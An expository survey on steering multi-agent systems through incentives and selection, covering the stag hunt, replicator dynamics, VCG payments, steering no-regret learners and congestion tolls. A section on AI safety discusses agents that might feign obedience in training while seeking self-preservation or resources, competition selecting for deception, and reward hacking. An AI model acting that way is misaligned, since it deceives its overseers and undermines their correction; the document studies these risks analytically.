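# Steering Multi-Agent Systems Through Incentives and Selection

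## What it means to steer agents through incentives

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, or agents, whose actions affect one another, such as drivers on a road network, bidders in an auction, bacteria in a flask or programs that trade for their owners. Someone who steers such a system through incentives, called the designer, changes what agents gain or lose by their behaviour, or which agents stay and multiply, without directly controlling what they do. An incentive is a reward, payment, tax or penalty that depends on what an agent does or on what results.

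The alternative to incentives is to prescribe what agents do, as when a programmer scripts every move of a warehouse robot or a city assigns each driver a route. Where the designer knows the right action for every case and controls the agents, prescription is usually simpler and easier to check. Incentives become attractive when either condition fails. A script covers only the situations its writer foresaw, whereas an agent with a stake in the result can adapt to a new one. The designer may also lack information that the agents have. A city does not know which drivers could easily travel an hour later, but a rush-hour charge will lead many of them to do so without the city having to ask who they are. Some agents also belong to other people. An exchange cannot rewrite its customers' trading programs, but it can set the fees they pay.

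Ownership matters especially for AI. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that conflict can persist even if every AI agent faithfully serves its own principal, because the principals' interests may diverge. Giving each agent better instructions would not remove that conflict, but changing what the agents gain from it might.

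### Agents, games and equilibria

Here, an agent is anything that selects among actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to select an action in each situation. The policy may be encoded in a person's habits, a bacterium's genes or a program's code. A reward, or payoff, is a number that measures how well the agent did. A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Because payoffs are set by the combination, one agent's best action may depend on what the others do.

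A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. This makes it stable, but it can still be bad for every agent in it. This happens in a social dilemma, where each agent does best for itself by taking an action that leaves the group worse off than if all had refrained.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), both receive 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator receives 1. Whatever the partner does, a player receives 1 more by defecting, so two self-interested players both defect and receive 2 each instead of 3. Defection has an externality, an effect on others' payoffs that the agent's own payoff does not reflect. A player who switches to defection gains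 1 but lowers the partner's payoff by 2. A designer who can observe defection could tax it at 1.5, for example, and cooperating would then be the better choice whatever the partner does. The tax changes what self-interested players choose by changing their payoffs, without telling them what to do.

### Learning and selection

An agent learns by adjusting its policy in response to its own rewards. A reinforcement learner, for example, is a program that tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought high rewards. Selection changes the mix of agents in a population because some leave more copies than others, even if no individual agent changes. The overview *Evolutionary Games* explains that in biology, a strategy is an inherited trait rather than a deliberate plan, and the payoff is average reproductive success, or fitness.

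The basic mathematical model of selection is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of the population that uses some strategy, f the fitness of that strategy, and f̄ the average fitness of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A strategy that does better than average spreads, and one that does worse shrinks. If a strategy is absent, its share of the population, x, is zero and stays zero however well the strategy would have done, so selection can only spread strategies that variation has already introduced.

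The equation describes an infinitely large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes a process for finite populations. At each step, a randomly chosen individual dies, and another, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, leaves a copy in the empty place. Occasionally the copy mutates and gets a random strategy instead of its parent's. Fitness equals 1 plus w times the game payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. When w is close to zero, the game has little effect and chance decides most replacements.

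Nowak and colleagues note that the same step can also describe imitation, with no deaths involved. An individual reconsiders its strategy, picks a "teacher" with probability proportional to the teacher's success, and imitates it. Learning by imitation and selection by birth and death thus follow the same mathematics, which is one reason theorems about evolving populations can apply to firms, traders or software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* likewise allows "evolution" to mean a change in beliefs and norms.

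Learning and selection both make successful behaviour more common, and both respond to the payoffs agents actually receive, regardless of what the designer intended. Both also depend on variation, since a learner that never tries an action cannot discover that it is rewarded. Learning requires agents that can adjust and a reward that reaches them. Selection can work without either, as long as agents differ, copies resemble their originals, and the designer, the market or the environment has some control over which agents persist.

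For AI systems, the boundary between learning and selection is a little blurred. Hammond and colleagues use "selection pressures" for both. They consider gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score in training, the most salient such pressure today, and compare it to the biological development of a single organism. In their analogy, decisions by developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban correspond to the forces that determine an organism's survival and reproduction. Under the definitions used here, gradient descent on one agent is learning, and the market's choice among models is selection. A deployed AI agent may be subject to both at once, and the two may favor different behavior.

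### The fitness landscape

The usual picture of selection is a fitness landscape, a map from possible traits or strategies to fitness. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced it in a paper for the 1932 International Congress of Genetics. Gavrilets's *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity* describes the paper as an attempt to explain Wright's earlier mathematical theory in plain terms. Each location on the landscape represents a combination of genes, and its height represents that combination's fitness. A population climbs the landscape because fitter variants leave more descendants.

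Wright worried that the climb could end too early. In a passage quoted by Pigliucci (2008) in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*, he wrote that in a rugged landscape "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while higher peaks may lie beyond valleys. Every small step away from a low peak leads down, so selection opposes it. Wright proposed that a species could escape by splitting into small, partly separate groups. Chance would carry some of them off the peak, one might land on the slope of a higher one, and its descendants could then spread by migration. Pigliucci reports that more than seventy years later, biologists still disagreed about how often this happens. He also doubts the picture itself, because Wright estimated that a true map would need about 9,000 dimensions, and so large a space may contain ways around a valley that no drawing on paper can show. The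 landscape is best treated as an aid to thought, but designers can face the same problem. A selection rule can rank the best outcome highest and still leave a population stuck at a mediocre one.

Payoffs can also depend on what others do. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Biological Games* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2004) objects that the metaphor of a fitness landscape suggests solid ground, whereas a population changes the landscape by moving across it. For example, the advantage of a given height for a tree depends on how tall its neighbours are, so a height that used to win sunlight no longer does if all the trees grow. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the fitness of a trait depends on how common it and its rivals are. The outcome need not maximise fitness or even be stable, and the paper lists oscillations and chaos among the possibilities.

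In the prisoner's dilemma, selection lowers the population's average payoff. Suppose a fraction x of a large population cooperates and pairs form at random. With the payoffs above, cooperators earn 1 + 2x on average and defectors earn 2 + 2x. Defectors always earn 1 more, so their share grows from any mixed starting point. The population's average payoff is 2 + x, which falls from 3 towards 2 as cooperation disappears. A designer who relies on selection to raise the average needs a reason to think the game is not of this kind.

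### The stag hunt

In many other steering problems, the good outcome is stable but hard to reach. The stag hunt, which Skyrms takes from a story by Rousseau, is an example. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while a hare is worth less but each hunter is certain to catch one alone.

| Your choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
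|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Each hunter does best by matching the partner, since stag yields 4 rather than 3 if the partner hunts stag, and hare yields 3 rather than 0 if the partner hunts hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, and a player who deviates alone from either gets less. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either will hunt hare.

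The same threshold applies to a population. If a share x hunts stag and pairs form at random, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3). The share of stag hunters grows when x is above 3/4 and shrinks when it is below. At exactly 3/4 the two strategies do equally well, but any small disturbance moves the population toward all stag or all hare. Each of these stable equilibria has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the population converges to it. The basin for hare runs from 0 to 3/4 and the basin for stag covers only the remaining quarter, although everyone gets a higher payoff when all hunt stag.

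Game theorists call stag payoff-dominant and hare risk-dominant. Nowak and colleagues test for risk dominance in a game of this type by comparing the totals each strategy earns against the two possible partners. Stag earns 4 + 0 and hare earns 3 + 3, so hare is risk-dominant, and in such games the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction. Skyrms reports that when a little random experimentation shifts the population from one equilibrium to the other, the population spends almost all of its time hunting hare. He adds that people in experiments do hunt stag at some risk to themselves, and he takes this as a sign that the theory leaves something out.

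Skyrms himself suggests that it leaves out who meets whom. In a model he built with Robin Pemantle, agents become more likely to return to partners with whom they have done well, so stag hunters learn to find one another. If they do so quickly, and players occasionally copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters slowly switch to hunting stag. If players instead choose the best reply to the last partner they met, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never interact with each other. The payoffs in the table are the same in both cases. A designer can evidently change the outcome by arranging who meets whom as well as by paying people, though a payment for hunting stag would also lower the 3/4 threshold directly.

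Repetition is another such lever, and it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 60% chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Some players always defect, while others cooperate until their partner defects and then always defect. Skyrms calculates that two of these conditional cooperators get 7.5 each and two constant defectors get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 4. Conditional cooperation is now the best reply to itself, and so is constant defection, which makes the game a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the change requires a chance of continuing above one half. Even at 60%, conditional cooperation is the better choice only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to adopt it too, so repetition makes cooperation stable but doesn't ensure that it starts.

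### How the proposal entered AI safety

To steer agents through incentives, the designer must be able to reward the right thing. The target property is what the designer wants of the whole system, such as high welfare, accurate answers or the absence of collusion. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in its place. Rewarding a proxy tends to make it a worse measure of the target property, which is commonly called Goodhart's law.

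In AI safety, an early version of the proposal appeared in posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing how to make AI systems do what people intend. The posts, written around the time of GPT-3, an early large language model, consider agents that developers might train together in rich simulated worlds. If the developers rewarded agents for gathering virtual food, the agents might learn to model the physics of their world, invent ways of communicating or form coalitions to outdo one another. The pressure to acquire these skills comes from the other agents, not from anything specified in the reward function. The same may be true of the pressure towards unwelcome motives, such as amassing resources for their own sake. Adjusting the reward for food would then give the designer little control over what the agents come to want.

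The proposal was to change the structure of the training environment. The main example separates a planner from a worker. The planner sees detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. The worker shares the planner's reward but receives only short commands, and the instructions change even mid-episode. To try to produce a worker motivated only to obey the planner, developers would train each worker with many planners on a wide range of tasks, so that any other goal would fail somewhere.

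It is far from clear that this would work, and the posts offer arguments rather than experiments. A commenter objected that an agent which already seeks self-preservation or resources could learn to obey because obedience serves those ends, and it would behave the same in training as an agent that valued obedience for itself. The author conceded the danger. He hoped to reduce it by introducing instructions early in training, before other motives were established, and by including many that conflicted with those motives. Obedience to simulated planners also might not carry over to humans.

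Hammond and colleagues extend the concern to deployed systems, where selection continues after training. They argue that competition could favour traits such as deception, aggression or spite, particularly if developers keep the agents that outperform others, because an agent then benefits when others do worse. Agents that adapt to each other can also develop capabilities that nobody planned. They cite an experiment in which agents learned to use tools and coordinate by playing a simple game of hide-and-seek. They suggest, among other remedies, designing training environments that reward cooperation, starting with easy cases and moving to harder ones as the agents improve.

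The argument from competition rests largely on theory and on analogy with human evolution. Hide-and-seek shows that competition can produce new abilities, but not that it produces malicious dispositions. Hammond and colleagues themselves list two open questions: whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any such effect would survive further training on other tasks.

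## Theorems about paying learners towards a chosen equilibrium

Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules and payments under which self-interested players will produce it. Game theory usually works in the other direction, predicting how players will behave under given rules. The classic results in mechanism design assume that players know what is best for them. More recent results cover players who learn by trial and error, which is closer to the problem of steering software agents.

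### Charging agents for the harm they do

A designer can ask each agent how much it values an item, but an agent may lie if it expects to gain by doing so. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting. It is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if this holds whatever the other agents report.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins the item for a gain of 3. Bidding 12 gives the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item. If the bidder values the item at only 5, an honest bid loses the auction, while a bid of 8 wins at a price of 7, for a loss of 2. Bidding honestly is never worse than bidding another amount, because the bid affects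 whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to more complicated choices. Each agent reports how much it values each possible outcome, and the designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays for its externality:

payment = (highest total value the others could have had without this agent) − (total value the others get in the chosen outcome).

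Garrido-Merchán works through an auction of two items, A and B. The first bidder wants only A, which is worth 6 to it, and the second wants only B, which is worth 5 to it. The third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. Giving A to the first bidder and B to the second yields 6 + 5 = 11, more than the 9 from giving both to the third. Each bidder pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the others get. Without the first bidder, the others would get 9, because the third would receive both items. With the first bidder present, they get 5, so it pays 9 − 5 = 4. Similarly, the second bidder pays 9 − 6 = 3. The third pays nothing because the others get 11 with or without it.

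Honesty is optimal because an agent's value for the chosen outcome, minus its payment, equals the outcome's total value to everyone minus a term that the agent's report cannot affect. The agent therefore wants the designer to maximise the true total, and an honest report lets the designer do so. For example, if the first bidder claimed to value A at only 3, the third bidder would win the pair and the first would lose its gain of 2.

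The guarantee covers only one agent lying at a time. If the first two bidders both claimed a value of 9, they would still win and neither would pay anything, because the total value claimed by the other bidders would be 9 with or without each of them. Someone who owned both bidding programs could easily arrange this. The payments also need not sum to zero. Here the seller keeps the 7, but a group without a seller would have to give the surplus to an outsider, since returning it to the agents could give them a reason to lie again.

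Garrido-Merchán also compares mechanism design to designing rewards for learning agents. The reward function corresponds to the payment rule, and the behaviour it induces to the equilibrium. Reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward in a way that fails its purpose, corresponds to a failure of incentive compatibility, because the intended behaviour does not earn the most reward. He concludes that every known limit on mechanisms is also a limit on reward engineering.

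Impossibility theorems carry over through the parallel better than solutions do. VCG works because the designer wants to maximise the sum of the agents' values, which can be calculated from their reports. When agents hack a reward, the designer has often left something it cares about out of that reward, and no payment formula can correct for a quantity that nobody has measured.

### A promise that costs nothing if it works

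The hunters in the stag hunt have no private information to report, only doubts about each other. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 method, k-implementation, suits such cases. The k is the amount the designer ends up paying. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method.

Hunting stag earns 4 with a partner and 0 alone, while hunting hare earns 3 either way. Suppose an outsider promises 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag while their partner hunts hare.

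| Your choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 + 3.1 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now the better choice whatever the partner does. Once both hunt stag, nobody hunts it alone, so the outsider pays nothing. The outsider still needs to have 3.1 available, or a reputation for paying, because the promise works only if the hunters believe it.

The same method works for any pure Nash equilibrium of a normal-form game. In such a game all players choose once and simultaneously, and in a pure equilibrium none of them randomises. The designer promises each player enough to cover its losses if it plays its part in the equilibrium and someone else does not. When the others play their parts, the player needs no payment, because in an equilibrium it has nothing to gain by deviating.

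This is also why the trick fails for outcomes that are not equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a player whose partner cooperates gains 1 by defecting. To keep both cooperating, a designer who can pay players but not tax them would have to give each at least 1 in every round of the game.

### Steering players who learn

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that players recognise a dominant action and take it. A learner may need many rounds to discover that an action is dominant, and it makes mistakes along the way. Zhang and colleagues study whether payments can still bring learners to a chosen equilibrium, which they call the steering problem.

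Players repeat the same game for T rounds. A mediator knows the game and has a target equilibrium. At the start of each round, the mediator sets a payment rule for each player. The payments can depend on what everyone does, but cannot be negative or exceed a cap. The players then choose their strategies and receive their payoffs from the game plus any payments.

The mediator knows almost nothing about how the players learn, except that their regret is low. A player's regret is the total it would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, minus what it actually earned, with payments included in both. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero. Standard algorithms keep total regret to about √T over T rounds, or about 100 after 10,000 rounds, which is 0.01 per round.

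Low regret does not guarantee a good outcome. Two hunters who always hunt hare have no regret, because each would have earned 0 by hunting stag alone.

Steering succeeds if the average payment per round and the directness gap both tend to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The directness gap is the difference between how often each outcome occurs and how often it would occur in the target equilibrium. Only payments the mediator actually makes count towards the average, so it can promise large sums as long as it rarely has to pay them.

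For normal-form games, Zhang and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and pay a player only when it plays its part in the target. It then receives

- α, a small bonus, if everyone else plays their part too;
- 1 + α if anyone else does not.

The extra 1 compensates the player for the others' deviations, like the promise to the lone stag hunter. The bonus breaks ties, since an indifferent learner might never settle on the target action. Together, they make the target action better than any other by at least α in every round, whatever the others do.

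The convergence rate follows from this margin. Each time a player strays from the target, its regret rises by at least α. If its regret after T rounds is at most R(T), it can have strayed in at most a share R(T)/(αT) of the rounds, ignoring constants. With n players, the average payment is then at most about

α + nR(T)/(αT),

where the first term is the bonus and the second is compensation for rounds in which somebody strayed. A larger α brings the players into line sooner but costs more once they are there. The two terms balance when α is about √(nR(T)/T). If regret grows like √T, both the average payment and the directness gap shrink like T^(−1/4).

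Halving either bound takes 16 times as many rounds, which is slow. With the theorem's constants, two players whose regret stays below √T would need about ten million rounds before both bounds fell to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and actual learners may converge much faster.

The total bill also keeps growing. The promise to the stag hunters would cost nothing if they always took a dominant action, but a no-regret learner may go on making mistakes for ever, provided they become rare. Zhang and colleagues prove that steering can fail under any fixed total budget B. Their proof uses a game with two equilibria and learners that favour the wrong one. After an initial phase, the learners leave it only in rounds when the mediator's offers stop it from being an equilibrium. In those rounds they can choose actions that cost the mediator more than 1/2. The budget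 therefore runs out after at most 2B such rounds, and the learners return to the wrong equilibrium for good. Their regret stays within the permitted bound because they accept a loss in only finitely many rounds. This is a worst-case result about some possible no-regret learners, and it doesn't imply that common algorithms behave this way.

### When the mediator sees only what happens

Many interactions unfold in steps, and a strategy is then a plan for every situation a player might reach. If the mediator can inspect these plans, a similar payment rule works at the same rate. Usually, though, the mediator will see only the actions players take, so it cannot reward a player for what that player would have done in a situation that never arose.

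Zhang and colleagues prove that no constant cap on payments is enough for all sequential games when the payer sees only the actual play. Their counterexample is a stag hunt with n players. In most rounds, chance picks one player to choose alone, and that player gets 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), chance instead starts a joint hunt, in which the players choose in turn from a random starting point. Everyone gets 1 if all choose stag, but 0 as soon as one chooses hare. The players cannot tell these situations apart, so each must choose the same way in both. All hunting stag and all hunting hare are both equilibria, and the stag equilibrium is twice as good.

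Suppose everyone is hunting hare. The mediator could pay a player for choosing stag when alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched, because players would still be randomly picked to choose alone. It could instead pay a player for opening a joint hunt with stag if someone then chooses hare. Those payments would stop once everyone hunted stag. However, a given player opens a joint hunt only 1/n times as often as it chooses alone, so the payment has to exceed n/2 to outweigh the 1/2 it would get from hare, and with enough players this is more than any fixed cap allows.

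Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the number of rounds. The mediator pays everyone a small bonus when all follow the target, and a large sum to those who follow it when somebody else does not. The table gives the rates for learners whose regret grows like √T.

| What the mediator observes | Target | Cap on one payment | Average payment | Directness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
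| All actions in a normal-form game | Given | Constant | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Full plans in a sequential game | Given | Constant | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Full plans in a sequential game | Computed while steering | Constant | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) |
| Only actual play in a sequential game | Given | Grows as T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |

At a rate of T^(−1/8), halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues got more encouraging results when they simulated learners that used CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm, on benchmark games such as a simplified form of poker. In most cases, a constant cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the learners to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. These results suggest that the counterexample is unusual, though they provide little evidence about learners that use other algorithms.

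Payments alone also cannot steer learners to every equilibrium in which players randomise. Suppose two players each gain 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they don't, while a third player loses 10 whenever they match. In the equilibrium that is best for the group, the first two choose at random and so match only half the time. But if the game with payments has an equilibrium without randomising, learners can always play that one instead. Then either they match, which defeats the mediator's purpose, or the mediator is making substantial payments to stop them from matching. If every equilibrium of the game with payments involves randomising, the mediator is again offering payments too large for their average to shrink to zero.

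The mediator can solve this by giving advice as well as money. It draws a recommendation at random and privately tells each player what to do. Following the advice is then a single, non-random strategy in an enlarged game, and the mediator can reward it as before. Zhang and colleagues show that a mediator who gives advice can steer players to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium. This broad class consists of outcomes in which a well-informed mediator makes recommendations and no player gains by disobeying.

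### Steering without payments

A mediator that knows something the players don't might try to steer them with information alone. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a game where two players repeatedly decide whether to invest. Investing pays z, plus a further amount if the other player also invests. This further amount is positive in good times and negative in bad times. Only the mediator knows whether times are good or bad, and it can send the players public signals about this. Unlike the mediator in Zhang and colleagues' work, it may want any combination of actions, including one that is not an equilibrium.

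They find that in some games the mediator cannot steer the players with information, even if it adds payments that vanish on average. It then has to pay a constant amount per round. For example, let z be 1 and let the further amount be +1 in good times and −5 in bad times, with both equally likely. A player whose partner always invests then loses 1 per round on average by investing too. Signals can persuade the players to invest in good times, but not in every round, because not every signal can be good news. To get both players to invest in every round, the mediator has to pay each of them at least 1 per round on average, or a no-regret learner will stop investing.

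Yorulmaz and colleagues find that a round of signals before the repeated game begins can start the players closer to the target, which speeds up convergence by a constant factor.

A controller who cannot change anyone's payoffs may also be able to steer the others by acting as one of the players. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) considers this case. The other players follow the regularised leader, which means they favour the actions that have earned most so far, subject to a term that keeps their strategies from jumping to extremes. The controller knows this and chooses its own actions to shape what they learn.

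The controller can bring a single learner to any strategy that gives every action positive probability if and only if two conditions hold. First, some mix of all the controller's actions must leave the learner indifferent among its own actions. Second, the controller's actions must be varied enough to shift the learner's relative payoffs in every direction.

The stag hunt meets both conditions. A controller who hunts stag three-quarters of the time makes the learner indifferent between stag and hare. By hunting stag more often than that, the controller can bring the learner arbitrarily close to always hunting stag, though the controller will sometimes catch nothing while the learner adapts. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet both conditions, because defection earns the learner 1 more whatever the controller does.

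For several learners, the paper gives conditions that are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. All its results assume continuous-time learning and a controller that knows the game and the type of learning rule. These results are therefore less general than the theorems about payments, which hold for any no-regret learner.

### Learning what the players want

In most of these models, the mediator needs to know the players' payoffs to set its payments. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Their mediator knows its own objective and the available actions, but must infer the players' preferences from how they respond to payments.

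With a single player, the method estimates how much worse an action is than the player's best action by trying different payments for it. Suppose the difference is 0.3. If the mediator offers more than 0.3, the action becomes the best one, and a no-regret learner will eventually take it most of the time. If the mediator offers less, the learner will mostly avoid it.

An offer close to 0.3 would leave the learner almost indifferent, so the mediator would learn little from its behaviour. The mediator therefore tests two offers at a time. If it knows only that the gap lies between 0 and 1, it tries 0.25 and 0.75, at least one of which must be far from the true gap. It counts a test as conclusive if the learner takes the action in at least three-quarters or at most one-quarter of the rounds. Each pair of tests shrinks the range to at most five-sixths of its previous width.

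With several players, the value of an action depends on what the others do. The mediator keeps the others' actions fixed by paying each of them 2 for a particular action, which is enough because payoffs differ by at most 1. It then tests the remaining player as before. It has to repeat this for every combination of actions, and ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. The number of rounds needed also grows with the square of the desired precision, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

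The mediator can learn only the differences in payoff between a player's own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could discover that defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, but not that defecting lowers the partner's payoff by 2, because none of the partner's choices would reveal the loss. The differences are enough for steering, since a player's incentives depend only on them. But the missing information is the externality, which matters a lot when choosing the outcome to steer towards. VCG gets that information by having agents report their values for whole outcomes.

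Yorulmaz and Başar then combine learning, computing the target and steering in a single procedure for sequential games, with a mediator who observes only actual play. With high probability, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best value the mediator could achieve in the class of equilibria they consider both shrink like T^(−1/4). The average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8). Apart from logarithmic factors, these rates match those Zhang and colleagues obtained for a mediator who knew the payoffs and the target in advance. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether a mediator could find its target while steering from observed play alone.

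In the new result, however, the mediator also gives each player a label, called a context, before each round. The result makes the additional assumption that a player learns separately in each context, starts afresh in a new one, and has low regret within each. This prevents habits formed in one test from distorting the next. A bidding algorithm is easy to program this way, but a person, or any agent with a single memory, would probably carry over what it had learned.

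### Do the assumptions fit real agents?

All the payment theorems for learners assume low regret. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption as mild, pointing out that other researchers also make it and that efficient algorithms satisfy it. It is weaker than assuming that players compute an equilibrium. Agents could achieve low regret by using such algorithms, but whether particular people, firms or AI agents do have low regret is an empirical question. The theorems also require the same game to repeat for a very large number of rounds and the players' preferences to stay the same.

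More worryingly, assuming low regret rules out some behaviour that a clever agent might prefer. Regret compares what a player earned with what another strategy would have earned if everyone else's actions and the payment offers had stayed the same. It does not account for how the other players or the mediator might have reacted.

Suppose the outsider in the stag hunt promised a lone stag hunter 6 instead of 3.1. Stag would still be dominant, and no-regret learners would still hunt it together for 4 each. But two hunters who took turns hunting stag alone would alternate between 6 and 3, averaging 4.5 each at the outsider's expense. They would earn more than the no-regret learners even though each would have regret, because it could have had 4 instead of 3 in the rounds when it hunted hare. If the promise is below 5, taking turns earns less than hunting together, but a mediator who is unsure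 of the payoffs may not know this limit. A patient agent could also exploit the tests of Yorulmaz and Başar by pretending to dislike an action, so that the mediator offers more for it later. The theorems are safest for agents that learn competently but do not plan around the mediator or collude.

The mathematics doesn't require the target to be good for the players, either. The mediator can choose any pure equilibrium, and in the stag hunt the bad one is cheaper to reach. An outsider can make hare dominant by promising slightly more than 1 to anyone who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag, since hare then earns slightly more than 4. This is about a third of the promise needed to make stag dominant, and it also costs nothing once both players hunt hare. Steering by play doesn't require a mediator. Zhang, Du and Dong suggest that a trader or seller could manipulate competitors' learning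 algorithms to produce prices in its own favor.

A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which Garrido-Merchán includes among the limits on designers, restricts how the agents can choose the target together. If a deterministic voting rule without payments can select any of three or more outcomes, either one voter dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. VCG avoids this limit by using payments, but it weighs each agent's wishes by how much that agent would pay.

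## Theorems about incentives in evolving populations

The theorems about learners cover only players who keep their regret low. Evolutionary game theory assumes less about individuals, who don't have to understand the game. Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average, so a designer can change how the population evolves by changing the payoffs.

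### Strategies that resist invasion

In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a test of whether selection will preserve a strategy once nearly everyone uses it. Let u(A, B) be the payoff to an individual who uses A against one who uses B. S is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every rival strategy M, either

- u(S, S) > u(M, S), or
- u(S, S) = u(M, S) and u(S, M) > u(M, M).

While M is rare, almost all meetings are with users of S, so the first comparison usually determines which strategy does better. If that comparison is a tie, the rare meetings with users of M determine it.

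In the stag hunt, stag and hare are both evolutionarily stable, since each is the best choice when everyone else makes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is stable. A population in which everyone uses an evolutionarily stable strategy is always at a Nash equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, it returns there after a small disturbance, but a large one may move it elsewhere. Stag hunters cannot displace hare hunters if they make up less than three-quarters of the population, and a designer can try to lower that threshold.

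### A subsidy that can end

If the designer pays a subsidy b to everyone who hunts stag, the replicator equation for the share x of stag hunters changes from dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3) to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x + b − 3),

and the threshold falls from 3/4 to (3 − b)/4. A subsidy of 1 lowers it to a half and a subsidy of 2 to a quarter. At 3 the threshold reaches zero, and hare is no longer evolutionarily stable.

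If a tenth of the population hunts stag, any subsidy above 2.6 puts the threshold below a tenth, so stag hunting spreads. Once more than three-quarters of the population hunts stag, the designer can stop paying, because stag then earns more than hare without the subsidy. If the designer stops before then, the population returns to hunting hare.

A larger subsidy costs less in total. When b = 3, the equation implies that x takes about 3.0 units of time to rise from a tenth to three-quarters, and the designer spends about 2.5 per member of the population. When b = 4, the same rise takes about 1.4 units of time and costs about 1.9 per member. The cost of each small increase in x is proportional to b/(4x + b − 3), which falls as b rises while x is below 3/4. For comparison, each member gains 1 per unit of time once everyone hunts stag instead of hare.

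Like the outsider in the previous section, the designer could also pay only those stag hunters whose partners hunt hare. These payments would fall to zero as hare hunters disappeared, but the designer would need to see who met whom.

Neither method helps if nobody hunts stag to begin with, since the replicator equation cannot introduce a strategy that is absent from the population. Temporary payments also fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation spreads only while the subsidy exceeds 1 and defection returns once the payments stop. A temporary incentive can move a population from one stable outcome to another, but the population will not stay at an unstable outcome after the incentive ends.

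### Charging each action its current externality

To use a temporary subsidy, the designer has to know which outcome is better. William Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002) considers a planner without this knowledge. The planner manages a road network and knows how traffic slows each road, but not how much anyone values a trip. It can count the cars on each road and charge tolls, but cannot track individual drivers. The VCG mechanism would get drivers to report their values honestly, but the planner would then have to assign routes and could not check that drivers took them.

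Sandholm's solution is a toll that changes with the traffic. If u drivers use a road and each takes time c(u), an additional driver delays each of the others by c′(u). The toll is the total delay imposed on the others, u·c′(u), at the current level of traffic.

A standard example has two roads between the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Without a toll, the narrow road is faster until everyone is on it, so everyone ends up taking it and the average trip lasts an hour. Splitting the drivers evenly between the roads (x = 1/2) would minimize the average travel time, x·x + (1 − x)·1, at 3/4 of an hour.

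On the wide road, an extra driver delays nobody, so the toll is zero. On the narrow road, c(x) = x and c′(x) = 1, so the toll is worth x hours of a driver's time. A driver's travel time and toll there add up to 2x hours. Drivers leave the narrow road if 2x is above 1 and join it if 2x is below 1, so they settle at an even split.

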